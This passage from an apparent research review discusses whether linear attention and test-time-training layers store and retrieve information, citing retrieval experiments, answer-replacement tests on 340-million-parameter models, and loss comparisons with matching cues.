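Training and testing layers of this kind on retrieval is an easier way to settle whether they can store and retrieve. *GradMem* (2026) trained small LaCT and TTT-Linear models to look up values by key. On the larger sets of pairs, the best LaCT runs outperformed GradMem's own memory with one write step, although LaCT's results varied widely between runs. GradMem with additional write steps did best overall. LaCT can therefore learn to retrieve, at least when the training data require it, even though it does not do so according to the mixing account.

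Lindqvist and Orvieto trained several linear attention language models and a softmax model, each with about 340 million parameters, on ordinary text. They replaced the answer in a document with a different one, so that a model could not rely on facts learned in training. When asked the original question, the model with Kimi Delta Attention gave the new answer in 14.4% of cases. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, it did so in 60.3%. The same change in prompt raised the softmax model's rate from 16.4% to 73.8%.

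The linear model keeps no list of past tokens, so the replacement answer could have reached the end of a long document only through the recurrent state. The model also produced that answer much more often when the prompt supplied a matching cue, as expected from a memory addressed by keys. Cues mattered in ordinary text too. When a rare word recurred at least 512 tokens after its first mention, the linear models' loss exceeded the softmax model's by 0.52 to 0.85 nats if the preceding word was the same both times, but by only 0.02 to 0.20 nats if it was different. All the models predicted the word better with the matching cue, but softmax attention improved the most.

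These behavioural results do not show which layer held the answer or which key it was stored under. The studies that edited trained states come closer to showing this, but Young's states came from gated layers and Hu's from layers with a squared-error loss. All five checks would be easiest on a trained layer with purely additive writes, because each write can be subtracted exactly.
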